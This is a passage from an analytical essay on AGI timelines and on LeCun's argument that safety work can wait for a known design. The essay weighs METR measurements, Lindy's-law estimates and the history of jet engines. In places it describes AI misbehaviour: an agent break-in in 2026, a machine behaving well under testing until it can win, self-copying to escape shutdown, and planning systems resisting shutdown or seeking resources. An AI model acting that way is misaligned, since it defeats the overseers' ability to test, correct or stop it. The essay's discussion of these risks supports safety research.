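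Forecasts based on these measurements have erred in both directions. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours that month. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low, because METR had just estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess. The harder tasks may explain this, but it is still a good reason not to revise a forecast because of one very uncertain measurement.

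### Where the skeptics still have evidence

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check and reinforcement learning therefore works best.

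The exception that LeCun made for mathematics and software development in Seoul in October 2026 fits this pattern. It means he can no longer claim that LLMs are incapable of producing anything new. He can still claim that they do so only where a machine can check whether the result is correct.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence is an experiment from August, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and further credits for experiments.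 The original authors then graded what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had used less than half of the money. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings, but neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours.

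Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan worked on both the experiment and the essay about the chasm, so the two are not independent. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that one badly designed agent caused the failures. An experiment at a single date can't show whether a gap is growing. Someone would have to repeat it to find out, as Kirgis and colleagues plan to do.

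METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Models could therefore be improving on both easy-to-score and hard-to-score tasks while the gap between the two grows, which would point to a delay more than to a permanent limit.

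Companies' own records suggest how large the gap is. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of two or three hours, compared with METR's 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that those extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a researcher who knows the project may finish in three hours what would take a newcomer a day or two. But a factor of 33 is hard to explain that way alone, and anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will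 do whole jobs should take the gap seriously.

METR compares agents with people who are like new hires on their first day, which also matters for the question of learning from little experience. People get much better over the following months, while an LLM with fixed weights can improve only through its notes. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days of criticism to learn from and learned very little. This is better evidence for LeCun's complaint that LLMs don't learn on the job than any comparison of how many bytes a child and a model take in.

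Vision is another weak point. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, gave 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. LeCun would expect weak vision in systems that learn mainly from language, though the high single-attempt scores suggest that the best models interpret most images correctly.

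Robots are further behind. In Seoul, as 박 reports, LeCun said that robots will have to do things nobody trained them to do, which will take a completely new kind of AI. The best-studied case is driving, which LeCun uses as an example of a skill people learn quickly. Waymo's published crash data compare well with human driving in the areas its cars serve. Yet in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving program, said that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". He pointed out that there were still few of them and that people often helped them remotely. These cars are not run by chatbots, so they are evidence about how much experience neural networks in general need. They also bear only indirectly on AGI if that means the full range of *intellectual* tasks. Few people would be reassured if a system could do every desk job but fell short of LeCun's standard because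 it could not load a dishwasher.

### What counts as an LLM

When skeptics said "LLM" in 2022, most people understood it to mean one kind of system. Developers have since added many features, so the term now covers a family of systems. Several of these features address objections that critics had raised.

| Since about | What developers added | Objection it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Training on people's ratings of answers | Predicting text does not make a model useful or reliable |
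| 2023 | Images | Text leaves out the physical world |
| 2024 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, and more computation per answer | The model spends the same effort on easy and hard questions |
| 2025 | Tools, files and notes that outlast a conversation | The model cannot act or remember |

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander offered Marcus a set of bets about AI, including one on whether the first AGI would be a "descendant" of existing models. Marcus objected that if it turned out to be half LLM and half symbolic software, both sides would claim to have won. He proposed that it would count as a paradigm shift if the field moved from making GPT-3 bigger to using an LLM as one component in a larger architecture, with a memory that it could write to and read from. The paper *Memorizing Transformers* had already given a transformer an external memory, and a reader asked whether that met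 the test. Today's agents come close to meeting it, but this is debatable too, because Marcus had in mind a memory for symbolic propositions and an agent's notes are mostly plain sentences. If they do count, Marcus was right that AI needed a paradigm shift, but the shift was complete within about three years, without a pause in progress that people outside the field would have noticed.

The premise that LLM-based systems will not reach AGI depends on what "LLM" means. If it means only what LeCun calls a "pure" LLM, the premise is probably true but leaves out nearly everything that companies sell. If it also includes reasoning training, tools, images and memory, the premise covers the systems companies sell, but there is much less evidence for it. Most of the technical objections were about pure LLMs. The broader claim is also hard to test, because supporters of LLMs can answer every failure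 by promising another addition, and skeptics can credit every success to the addition rather than the LLM.

Both sides could avoid this by agreeing on a definition in advance. They might define a large language model as any system that gets most of its knowledge from pretraining a network to predict tokens, whatever else developers attach to it. They would then choose an open-ended task and a deadline. For example, a skeptic might predict that no such system will produce a paper that passes the test of Kirgis and colleagues by the end of 2028. A skeptic who accepted those terms would risk being proved wrong, as LeCun did with his table example.

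The same ambiguity affects the survey that skeptics cite most often. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. People often repeat this as a finding about LLMs, as Bouchard did, but the question was about "current AI approaches". Respondents had to decide whether that included reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had been in commercial products for only a few months when the report appeared.

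The result is good evidence that most researchers did not think scale was enough, and they knew the field much better than the public did. They answered before GPT-5 and before the proofs of 2026, so some may have changed their minds. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive, whether a modest addition to current systems might produce it, or whether some other approach was close. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030 from an LLM with a new kind of memory could have given the same answer, "very unlikely", as one who expected it in 2200.

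## How long a different architecture would take

Anyone who thinks LLMs will never reach AGI still has to estimate when something else will. LeCun usually responds to calls for preparation by comparing AI to a cat rather than giving a year, but he has answered interviewers' questions about timing several times.

### LeCun's dates

In June 2023, Yann LeCun said that researchers were still missing essential concepts and that human-level AI would take years if not decades, according to a BBC report that 21st Century Chronicle reprinted. Late that year, he ruled out AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*.

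LeCun gave his reasons in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Machines would have to learn from video how the world works, remember what they learned, reason, and plan in layers. Engineers would then have to make these abilities work together. He thought this would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because researchers would run into problems nobody had encountered yet.

LeCun's next estimates were shorter. Around December 2024, he told a panel at Johns Hopkins that AGI was still several years away, but not decades or centuries, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes another session, in which he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, probably through designs beyond LLMs. He was more guarded at Brown in April 2026.

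| When he spoke | What he said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Any danger is "another few decades" off | About 2036 to 2046 |
| June 2023 | Years if not decades | No clear date |
| Late 2023 | Not in the next five years | After 2028 |
| March 2024 | At least a decade, probably much more | 2034 at the earliest |
| Around the end of 2024 | Several years, but not decades | Perhaps around 2030 |
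| April 2026 | At best "on a good path" within five years | After 2031 |

It is hard to reconcile the answer that AGI will probably take much more than a decade with the answer that it is not decades away. The two shortest estimates are reporters' paraphrases, and one of them describes only what could happen, so the podcast answer deserves the most weight. But even that answer is compatible with AGI arriving in 2034. On the same podcast, LeCun, then 63, said he hoped his own approach might succeed before he had to retire.

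His predicted date for AGI has hardly changed since 2016, even though he has argued since 2022 that LLMs are a dead end. Ten of the years he expected it to take have now passed.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described in 2025 how the meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no evidence that it would arrive within about 30. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to justify putting the chance of advanced AI by 2036 above 10%. The two sides disagreed about the date, but it made sense for both to treat a couple of decades as soon enough to prepare for. By the pre-ChatGPT definitions, LeCun's podcast answer is at the border of a short timeline, and his estimate of 5 to 10 years is well inside it.

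One reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines have become short only among people in tech. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them. The physicists may not have known what current AI can do, as the reader admitted, but AI researchers may also underestimate physics. The objection is a fair warning against treating one industry's change of mood as evidence about AGI. But it doesn't help someone who relies on LeCun, because he works in that industry and his timelines are short by the old standard.

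Other people who doubt current designs also give fairly near dates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, accepts a mild version of LeCun's claim. He said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy, in an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, thought it would take about a decade to give AI agents the abilities they lack, such as the ability to keep learning.

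### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander tried to estimate the wait for a new paradigm from the dates of earlier ones. He used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

Suppose that a wait has already lasted a years, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait. If the wait is going to last more than t further years, today must fall within the first a/(a + t) of it. The chance of that is

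a/(a + t)

This probability is one half when t = a, so the wait has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. It is three quarters when t = a/3, so the wait has a 25% chance of ending within a third of the time it has already lasted.

Alexander chose a starting event to match each skeptic's view. LeCun accepts deep learning but thinks the field went wrong with LLMs, so his view calls for an advance about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017. That sets *a* at nine years and the 25% point at three years. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning itself. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which sets *a* at 16 years and the 25% point at a little over five.

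The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, which he dates to 1967. Someone who thinks AGI needs another step that large gets a 25% chance of it arriving within about 20 years. The last row of the table applies the rule to AGI itself instead of to a new paradigm, counting from the start of the field about 70 years ago.

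| Start of the wait | Years so far | 25% chance within | Even chance within | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 74% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 61% |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 30% |
| AI as a field, about 1956 | 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 26% |

A method that gives anything from 3 to 23 years can't settle much by itself. The choice of event also depends partly on hindsight. Few people in 2017 knew that the transformer would matter so much, and the next advance of that size may already be a few years old but unrecognized. Still, a skeptic should find the right-hand column more worrying than the spread is reassuring, because even the longest wait in the table leaves about a one-in-four chance that it ends within the 25-year lead time used as an example earlier.

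Past landmarks give a rough check on the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given the same 25% chance within three years that it gives today. The next landmark on Alexander's list took another 34 years. The rule gave a wait that long a chance of about 21%, so this doesn't refute it, but anyone who had quoted only the three-year figure would have looked wrong for decades. Alexander nonetheless treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. Discoveries may get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, but he argues that growing numbers of researchers tend to keep the pace roughly constant, and that AI has attracted researchers unusually fast. Most of those researchers work on LLMs, however, so "upper bound" is too strong.

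### If one advance is not enough

Alexander's figure of three years is the wait for a single advance. LeCun wrote in 2022 that nobody knew how many concepts were missing, and on the podcast he listed at least three or four abilities. If AGI needs several new ideas, the wait would be much longer.

Suppose that each missing idea is as big as the transformer, and that the wait for each follows the same rule with a equal to nine years. If researchers pursue k ideas at once and the waits are independent, the chance of having them all within t years is

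(t/(9 + t))^k

If the ideas have to come one after another, each wait begins only when the last one ends, and the total grows faster.

| Advances needed | 25% chance within, if pursued together | 25% chance within, if one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 12 years |
| 3 | 15 years | 25 years |

This is the best reply to Alexander, and it uses his own rule. If three ideas are needed in sequence, the 25% point moves from 2029 to about 2051. But the reply requires a reason to think three are needed, and LeCun's list is only weak support, because one idea can supply several abilities. The transformer proved useful for translation, programming and images, and nobody had to invent a separate network for each. LeCun's unseen problems are a reason to think more ideas may be needed, since no list can include them.

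### From an idea to a working system

A new paradigm also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading lab willing to commit to it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

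LeCun said something similar on the podcast while making a different point. He expected any breakthrough to spread through the industry very quickly, and recalled that others had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months. He said that just knowing something is possible makes it worth investing the time to do it.

But ChatGPT was not AGI, and after nine years transformers still haven't produced it. If a new design also needs nine years to mature, Alexander's 25% point moves from three years to 12, or about 2038. If three advances are needed in sequence, followed by the same nine years, it moves to 34 years. A skeptic can therefore put the 25% point beyond the lead time, but only by assuming a good deal, and even then the chance of AGI within 25 years is about 14%.

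In October 2025, Bouchard and Byrnes argued about how long a different architecture would take. They agreed that LLMs would not become AGI. Bouchard had put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, and had called it "extremely unlikely" that a newly discovered paradigm could become working AGI in that time. Byrnes answered that he would not have bothered to reply to an estimate of "below 20%", but that nobody could justify "below 0.1%".

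Byrnes asked readers to imagine hearing in 2018 that an approach found in only a paper or two, and taken seriously by almost nobody, would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years. In that time, AI would go from failing an eighth-grade science test to passing doctoral exams in every field. The prediction would have sounded absurd, but LLMs fulfilled it. Byrnes thought a sensible starting estimate was roughly even odds that the next paradigm would develop as quickly. He added that today's researchers have far more computing power and better software than those of 2018.

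Bouchard was not persuaded, arguing that if LLMs are not a path to AGI, their rise shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, and if they are, seven years was not enough. Bouchard also gave examples of slower progress, such as the four decades or so between backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks (1970, by Bouchard's dating), and the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012). LeCun's own estimate of at least a decade came to at least 12 years when counted from his 2022 paper. Asked for the reason behind "extremely unlikely", Bouchard called it an intuition from watching progress in AI and said the 0.1% figure had never applied to this one step.

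Neither set of examples is much use alone. Byrnes picked the fastest rise in the history of the field. For most of the period Bouchard picked, computers were too slow to reveal how well backpropagation could work, so that period is a poor guide to a time when fast enough computers already exist.

Byrnes's better point is that the seven years need not begin with a new idea, because the right one may already be in one of the many unfashionable research programs that have been under way for years. He agreed that getting from the first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years, but disputed that it takes that long from the last obscure paper, after which the results are impressive enough that everybody notices. He guessed that if people wait for a system that uses language and solves problems beyond current LLMs, they will have between zero and two years left. That guess rests on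 his own theory of how intelligence works, which few researchers share.

His point about the start still undermines the 0.1% estimate. Let c be the chance that the right idea already exists or will appear soon, and m the chance that it then matures in the time remaining. The probability of AGI by this route is c × m. If c is 20%, m has to be below 0.5% to keep the product under 0.1%. But Bouchard called c basically unknowable, and if it could be close to 1, m has to be below about 0.1%, which is too small a number to base on intuition. "Below 20%" is much easier to defend, but it is nowhere near low enough to make worry premature.

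### What could shorten or lengthen the wait

Existing computer clusters may already be large enough to match a human brain. LeCun told Fridman that doing so would take roughly 100,000 to a million GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and might happen in the next couple of decades. Several companies already run clusters at the lower end of that range. At half a kilowatt to a kilowatt per chip, 100,000 GPUs draw 50 to 100 megawatts, compared with 25 watts for a brain, so the first such machine would be very expensive to run. LeCun said new hardware would be necessary to make the technology ubiquitous, which is much harder than building it once.

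Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Byrnes thinks it is much less than today's LLMs use. Bouchard mentioned a pessimistic estimate that matching a brain would take at least 300 times as much electricity as the United States consumes. He pointed out that a company can afford a supercomputer for a product that works, but most researchers can't get one to try out an unproven idea. If a new design's advantages appear only at a very large scale, the existing data centers will help much less than Alexander expects, because their owners will have no reason to lend them.

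Funding for alternatives to LLMs is growing from a small base. Dina reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, then raised $1.03 billion. That is a large sum for a company with an unproven design, but small compared with spending on LLMs. LeCun told his audience at Brown University that the industry had bet "hundreds of billions" on them. Even if that means only $200 billion, AMI Labs has raised about half a percent of that amount. Bouchard cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund.

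Alexander expects this imbalance to last as long as LLMs keep improving, since a leading lab would take a risk by turning to anything else. If LLMs stall, he thinks the labs will find a replacement among existing proposals within a few months. When pretraining slowed, developers turned to reinforcement learning on reasoning, and progress continued. That is a partial precedent, because they were adding a stage of training to models they already had. Replacing the models would mean new software, new data and many failed training runs, so a few months seems too short, and a few years would be less surprising.

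The concentration of money on LLMs is a good reason to expect a different architecture to take longer, but only while LLMs are still improving. A skeptic who relies on this argument can't also assume LLMs will stall soon, because a stall would free that money for other architectures.

The research problems may be a more lasting obstacle. Hierarchical planning, which LeCun's JEPA has not solved, has been a known problem for decades. If it has gone unsolved for 40 years, Alexander's rule implies a 25% chance of a solution within about 13 years and an even chance that it will remain unsolved for another 40. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current world models remain brittle.

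In The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (December 2025), however, LeCun argued that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, and that getting from there to human level is easier. If so, most of the wait comes before he would start to take worry about AI catastrophe seriously, and the rest could be short.

AI itself may speed up the search. Alexander expects progress to accelerate once AI systems contribute to research, which they already do to some extent. The evidence so far suggests they would be better at testing designs than inventing them. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering themselves but produced poor research.

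Testing could still matter a great deal if Byrnes is right that the missing idea may already be in an obscure paper. Agents could rebuild thousands of neglected proposals and train a small version of each, which no group of people has had the patience to do. They would also have a score to aim at, such as prediction error or a robot's success rate, and current models do best at work that a computer can grade. But small trials can mislead, because some methods look excellent in a small model and stop helping in a large one. Large training runs cost too much to repeat thousands of times. Agents also can't make those runs go twice as fast, so even if they doubled the pace of all the other research, a 12-year program would still take more than six years.

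All of this requires only that LLMs be useful to the people trying to design AGI, not that they become AGI themselves. LeCun concedes that LLMs do more than replay existing knowledge in two fields, mathematics and software development. In the notation used earlier, better LLMs can raise q, the chance that another route succeeds, even if p, the chance that LLMs themselves reach AGI, stays at zero.

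## Whether preparation must wait for a known design

The last premise is that useful preparation can wait. LeCun defends it by claiming that nobody can make a machine safe before somebody knows how to build it. If he is right, then even if the design for AGI is only two years away, researchers who start on safety today will spend those two years guessing and will have to begin again when they see the design. Ng's case for waiting relied on a forecast that AGI was hundreds of years away. LeCun's does not, so people who no longer believe forecasts like Ng's can still use it to argue that worry is premature.

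### The turbojet

LeCun usually makes the point with jet engines. In June 2023, he compared questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" (Fortune, 2023). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, he said, and engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. That October, he told the Financial Times that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925.

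The following May, a researcher leaving OpenAI said people needed to learn how to control machines much smarter than themselves. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes the start of LeCun's reply, in which he repeated his demand for a design smarter than a house cat. He then imagined someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

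LeCun gave his fullest explanation in a version of the argument set in 1920, which the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces. He wrote that AI will become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did. He thought that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. He did not expect the work to be easy, but he thought people were "discussing the sex of angels" until somebody had a "semi credible design".

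LeCun claims that people cannot prepare yet and that it is safe to wait. The history of the jet engine only partly supports each claim.

The year 1930 is a poor example of a time when it was too early to discuss turbojet safety. That January Frank Whittle, an officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet, and he could have said a fair amount about its dangers. Engineers had been building steam turbines since the 1880s and knew that fast rotors can burst and hot metal weakens, both of which would be problems for Whittle's engine. They had also known since the 19th century, when railway axles kept breaking, that repeated loads can crack metal even if each is much smaller than the load that would break it at once.

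Nobody in Whittle's day could have worked out on paper how long a blade of a particular alloy would last, or all the ways the airflow through a compressor might break down. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, while designing a reliable one takes expertise. That is true, but a list of likely failures still helps the designer. A better point in his favor is that AI has no established theory comparable to thermodynamics, so somebody thinking about the safety of AGI today has less to work with than Whittle had.

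### Time between the design and the danger

Frank Whittle filed a patent for his jet engine design in 1930 and first ran an engine in 1937. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying paying passengers in 1952, 22 years after the patent filing. Waiting for a known AGI design before preparing would be much safer if the gap between design and use were that long than if it were shorter.

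Making AGI safe would take B years of work that people can do before the design exists and A years that they can do only afterward. G is the number of years from the design to a dangerous machine. If people have finished the early work when the design appears, they will be in time as long as A is no more than G. If they wait for the design before starting, they will be in time only if A + B is no more than G. LeCun claims that none of the work can be done before the design exists, which would make B zero.

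Suppose that people could do 15 years of the earlier example's 25-year program before seeing the design. The table shows the years to spare if the gap is as short as that between the transformer and ChatGPT, or as long as that between Whittle's application and the Comet.

| | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early work finished, 10 years left | −5 | 12 |
| No early work done, 25 years left | −20 | −3 |

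If LeCun is right that B is zero, the bottom row applies whatever anyone does now. Waiting then makes nothing worse, but protections are late in both columns. So the claim that nobody can start yet is reassuring only if the later work is quick or the first failures are mild. LeCun does not expect the work to be quick. He told TIME that airliners took decades to become very safe, and he has rejected the idea that anyone could solve AI alignment, the problem of giving machines the right goals, in four years. His case for waiting therefore depends on the first failures being mild.

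### Learning from accidents

Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing all 56 people aboard. After the first crash, in January, the airline grounded its fleet. Engineers fixed everything they thought might have been responsible, and flights resumed in March. The second aircraft broke up two weeks later. Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as thousands of flights would have done, until it cracked. The cause was metal fatigue, which had also broken the railway axles.

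This is the kind of refinement LeCun describes, and it worked, but many people died in the process. TIME's editors added a note to his interview pointing out that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Still, each crash killed a limited number of people, and the airline could ground the remaining Comets while investigators looked for the cause.

LeCun expects researchers to be able to test AI as they develop it. He told TIME that his opponents imagine somebody switching on an untested superintelligence, which he compared to putting a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. TechSpot reports his view that researchers will first reach something like the intelligence of a rat. He expects that system to run in a data center with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Schneier reaches a similar conclusion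 in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quoting Rodney Brooks's joke that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" will come long before the really dangerous ones.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is evidence for this view, since it was a serious failure that people survived and could study. But an airplane behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and a capable machine with bad goals might not. Byrnes compares such a machine to officers planning a coup, who cooperate until they expect to win rather than making a series of gradually stronger attempts. The danger can therefore grow for years without the visible problems getting any worse. Nobody has shown that future machines will behave this way, but passing a test would not prove that they won't.

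To "realize it's not safe," a builder also needs a test good enough to find out. Developing that test is preparation, and the test has to be ready when the machine is. If one company stops because its machine looks dangerous, its competitors may continue because they have a weaker test or need the money more.

Whether people could recover from a first failure of AGI depends on what the machine had done before they noticed. If it was still in one data center, they could turn it off and investigate. If it had copied itself to computers around the world, they couldn't shut it down the way regulators ground a fleet of airplanes. LeCun's own argument about compounding errors applies here. If each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through 20 generations is 0.99^20, or about 82%. He would say that the chance of such a failure is far below 1%,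 or that it falls as engineers learn. He may be right, but a comparison with airplanes can't show that he is, because no airplane crash could have ended aviation.

### George and Byrnes

Dileep George and Steven Byrnes are useful to compare because both expect AGI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, not from LLMs. In *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (2023), George compared today's models to airships. In this analogy, OpenAI is one of the successful zeppelin companies, while George and a few others are the Wright brothers, whose machine performs much worse for now but will eventually win.

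George argued for waiting in *Dileep George*, an interview with Faggella on a podcast about what should come after human intelligence. As Byrnes understands it, George thinks that AGI will develop gradually, that people will notice the problems it causes and adapt, and that strong AI can remain a tool.

George's airship comparison is a little awkward for this case. He himself points out that the Hindenburg burned in 1937, more than 30 years after the invention of the airplane. Airships kept attracting passengers for decades while the technology that would replace them was improving elsewhere. If LLMs are like airships, most people will be paying attention to LLMs while somebody builds AGI another way.

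Byrnes also argues that a machine would learn faster than a person, which is part of the reason he expects at most about two years' warning. It could read and practice faster, and many copies could learn in parallel and then pool what they had learned. He guesses that training one to the level of a competent adult would take months, rather than the 20 years a person takes to grow up.

Byrnes also doubts that people reliably deal with problems they can see. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly kept a huge bioweapons program going. In early 2020, commentators mocked concern about COVID by comparing deaths so far with deaths from flu, while cases were growing exponentially. Similarly, people might respond to a small problem with AGI by fixing only that problem and concluding that AGI causes only small ones. Byrnes admits he picked examples that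 support his view. People did learn from failures in aviation, so his examples show only that adaptation can fail.

His strongest argument is that researchers already know enough to start some of the work. They don't have the cortical algorithm, but they know roughly what type of system it would be part of, one that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan how to earn rewards. That is enough to see that good motives will not appear by themselves. MuZero, a DeepMind program of this type, learns to play games by trying to raise its score. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever rather than become kind.

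Someone has to design the machine's drives. Byrnes says the brain's basic drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Reverse-engineering the cortex, as George is trying to do, would therefore teach researchers how to build the intelligence but almost nothing about how to make it care about people. If that is right, waiting for the design would not help them with motivation. Byrnes wants researchers to work on motivation first, and he hopes George will be one of them.

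All this relies on Byrnes's theory of the brain, and if AGI turns out to work differently, some of his research will be useless. But the point about drives also applies to other designs. LeCun's proposed machine also plans with a world model, and its hard-wired objectives serve the same function as drives. Byrnes examined that part of LeCun's 2022 outline in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He concluded that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody solves a hard problem about what the objectives should be.

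LeCun told TIME that writing such objectives is easier than people think because it resembles writing laws. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* replied that people break laws all the time and that many governments have awful ones. This is a technical argument about the safety of a machine that does not exist, and LeCun, who told TIME that he had "thought about this for years", is taking part in it.

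### What would survive a new design

Some safety work really does depend on the design.

| Kind of work | What a new design could make obsolete | What would probably carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a model's internals | Maps of particular mechanisms inside transformers | Methods for finding what a neural network represents |
| Training models to behave well | Most methods that work by rating or correcting text | Experience of how training goes wrong |
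| Theory of goals and incentives | Results about how LLMs play roles | Reasons why a planning machine might resist shutdown or seek resources |
| Evaluation | Tests that consist of typed questions | Realistic tasks, human results to compare with, tests of dangerous abilities |
| Containment | Very little | Isolated networks, limits on access, ways to stop a machine |
| Incident reporting | Definitions that mention only language models | Duties to report, protected channels, trained investigators |
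| Law and institutions | Thresholds based on the computing power used in training | Disclosure rules, liability, inspectors who know the industry |

LeCun's premise is closest to true for research on models' internals. A detailed account of how a transformer does arithmetic would be of mostly historical interest if AGI were not a transformer. But a JEPA is still a neural network, so researchers could use many of the same methods to work out what it represents. If AGI is less like today's networks, as Byrnes expects, they might keep only the general approach.

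Before LLMs, safety researchers mostly wrote about machines that pursue objectives, and much of that work fit chatbots badly. This counts in LeCun's favor, because they had prepared for one design and got another. But if he is right that AGI will plan its actions to satisfy objectives, the older theory will become relevant again. Skeptics who expect his architecture to succeed therefore have more reason than most to want work on it to continue.

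Evaluation depends less on a system's design, since METR could give its tasks to any kind of agent. Containment hardly depends on design, and the same is true of defenses outside AI, such as having DNA manufacturers screen orders for parts of viruses.

Incident reporting systems and laws can last for decades if people define them by what happens rather than by how the machine works. Britain set up a branch to investigate air accidents in 1915, long before anyone had designed a jet, and that branch helped investigate when Comet jet airliners crashed in the 1950s.

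Research on the internals of LLMs is valuable if LLMs do reach AGI, and it may help prevent misuse even if they don't. LeCun can fairly argue that some of today's technical work would not carry over to his new paradigm, but that gives institutions almost no reason to wait for the paradigm before they prepare.

### Pauses and regulation

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the best argument for delay in policy. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he considered most proposals for governing it premature. For example, nobody knew whether future systems would learn on the job by reading ever longer contexts or by updating their weights, and he thought the two would need very different rules. Early rules tend to stay in place, so a bad guess could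 lock society into a poor arrangement.

Ball's argument applies to laws that are hard to undo. It is not a reason to delay research, which does not commit anyone to a policy. He already supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they would help in almost any future. He opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024 but backed its successor in 2025, after models that reason in writing impressed him.

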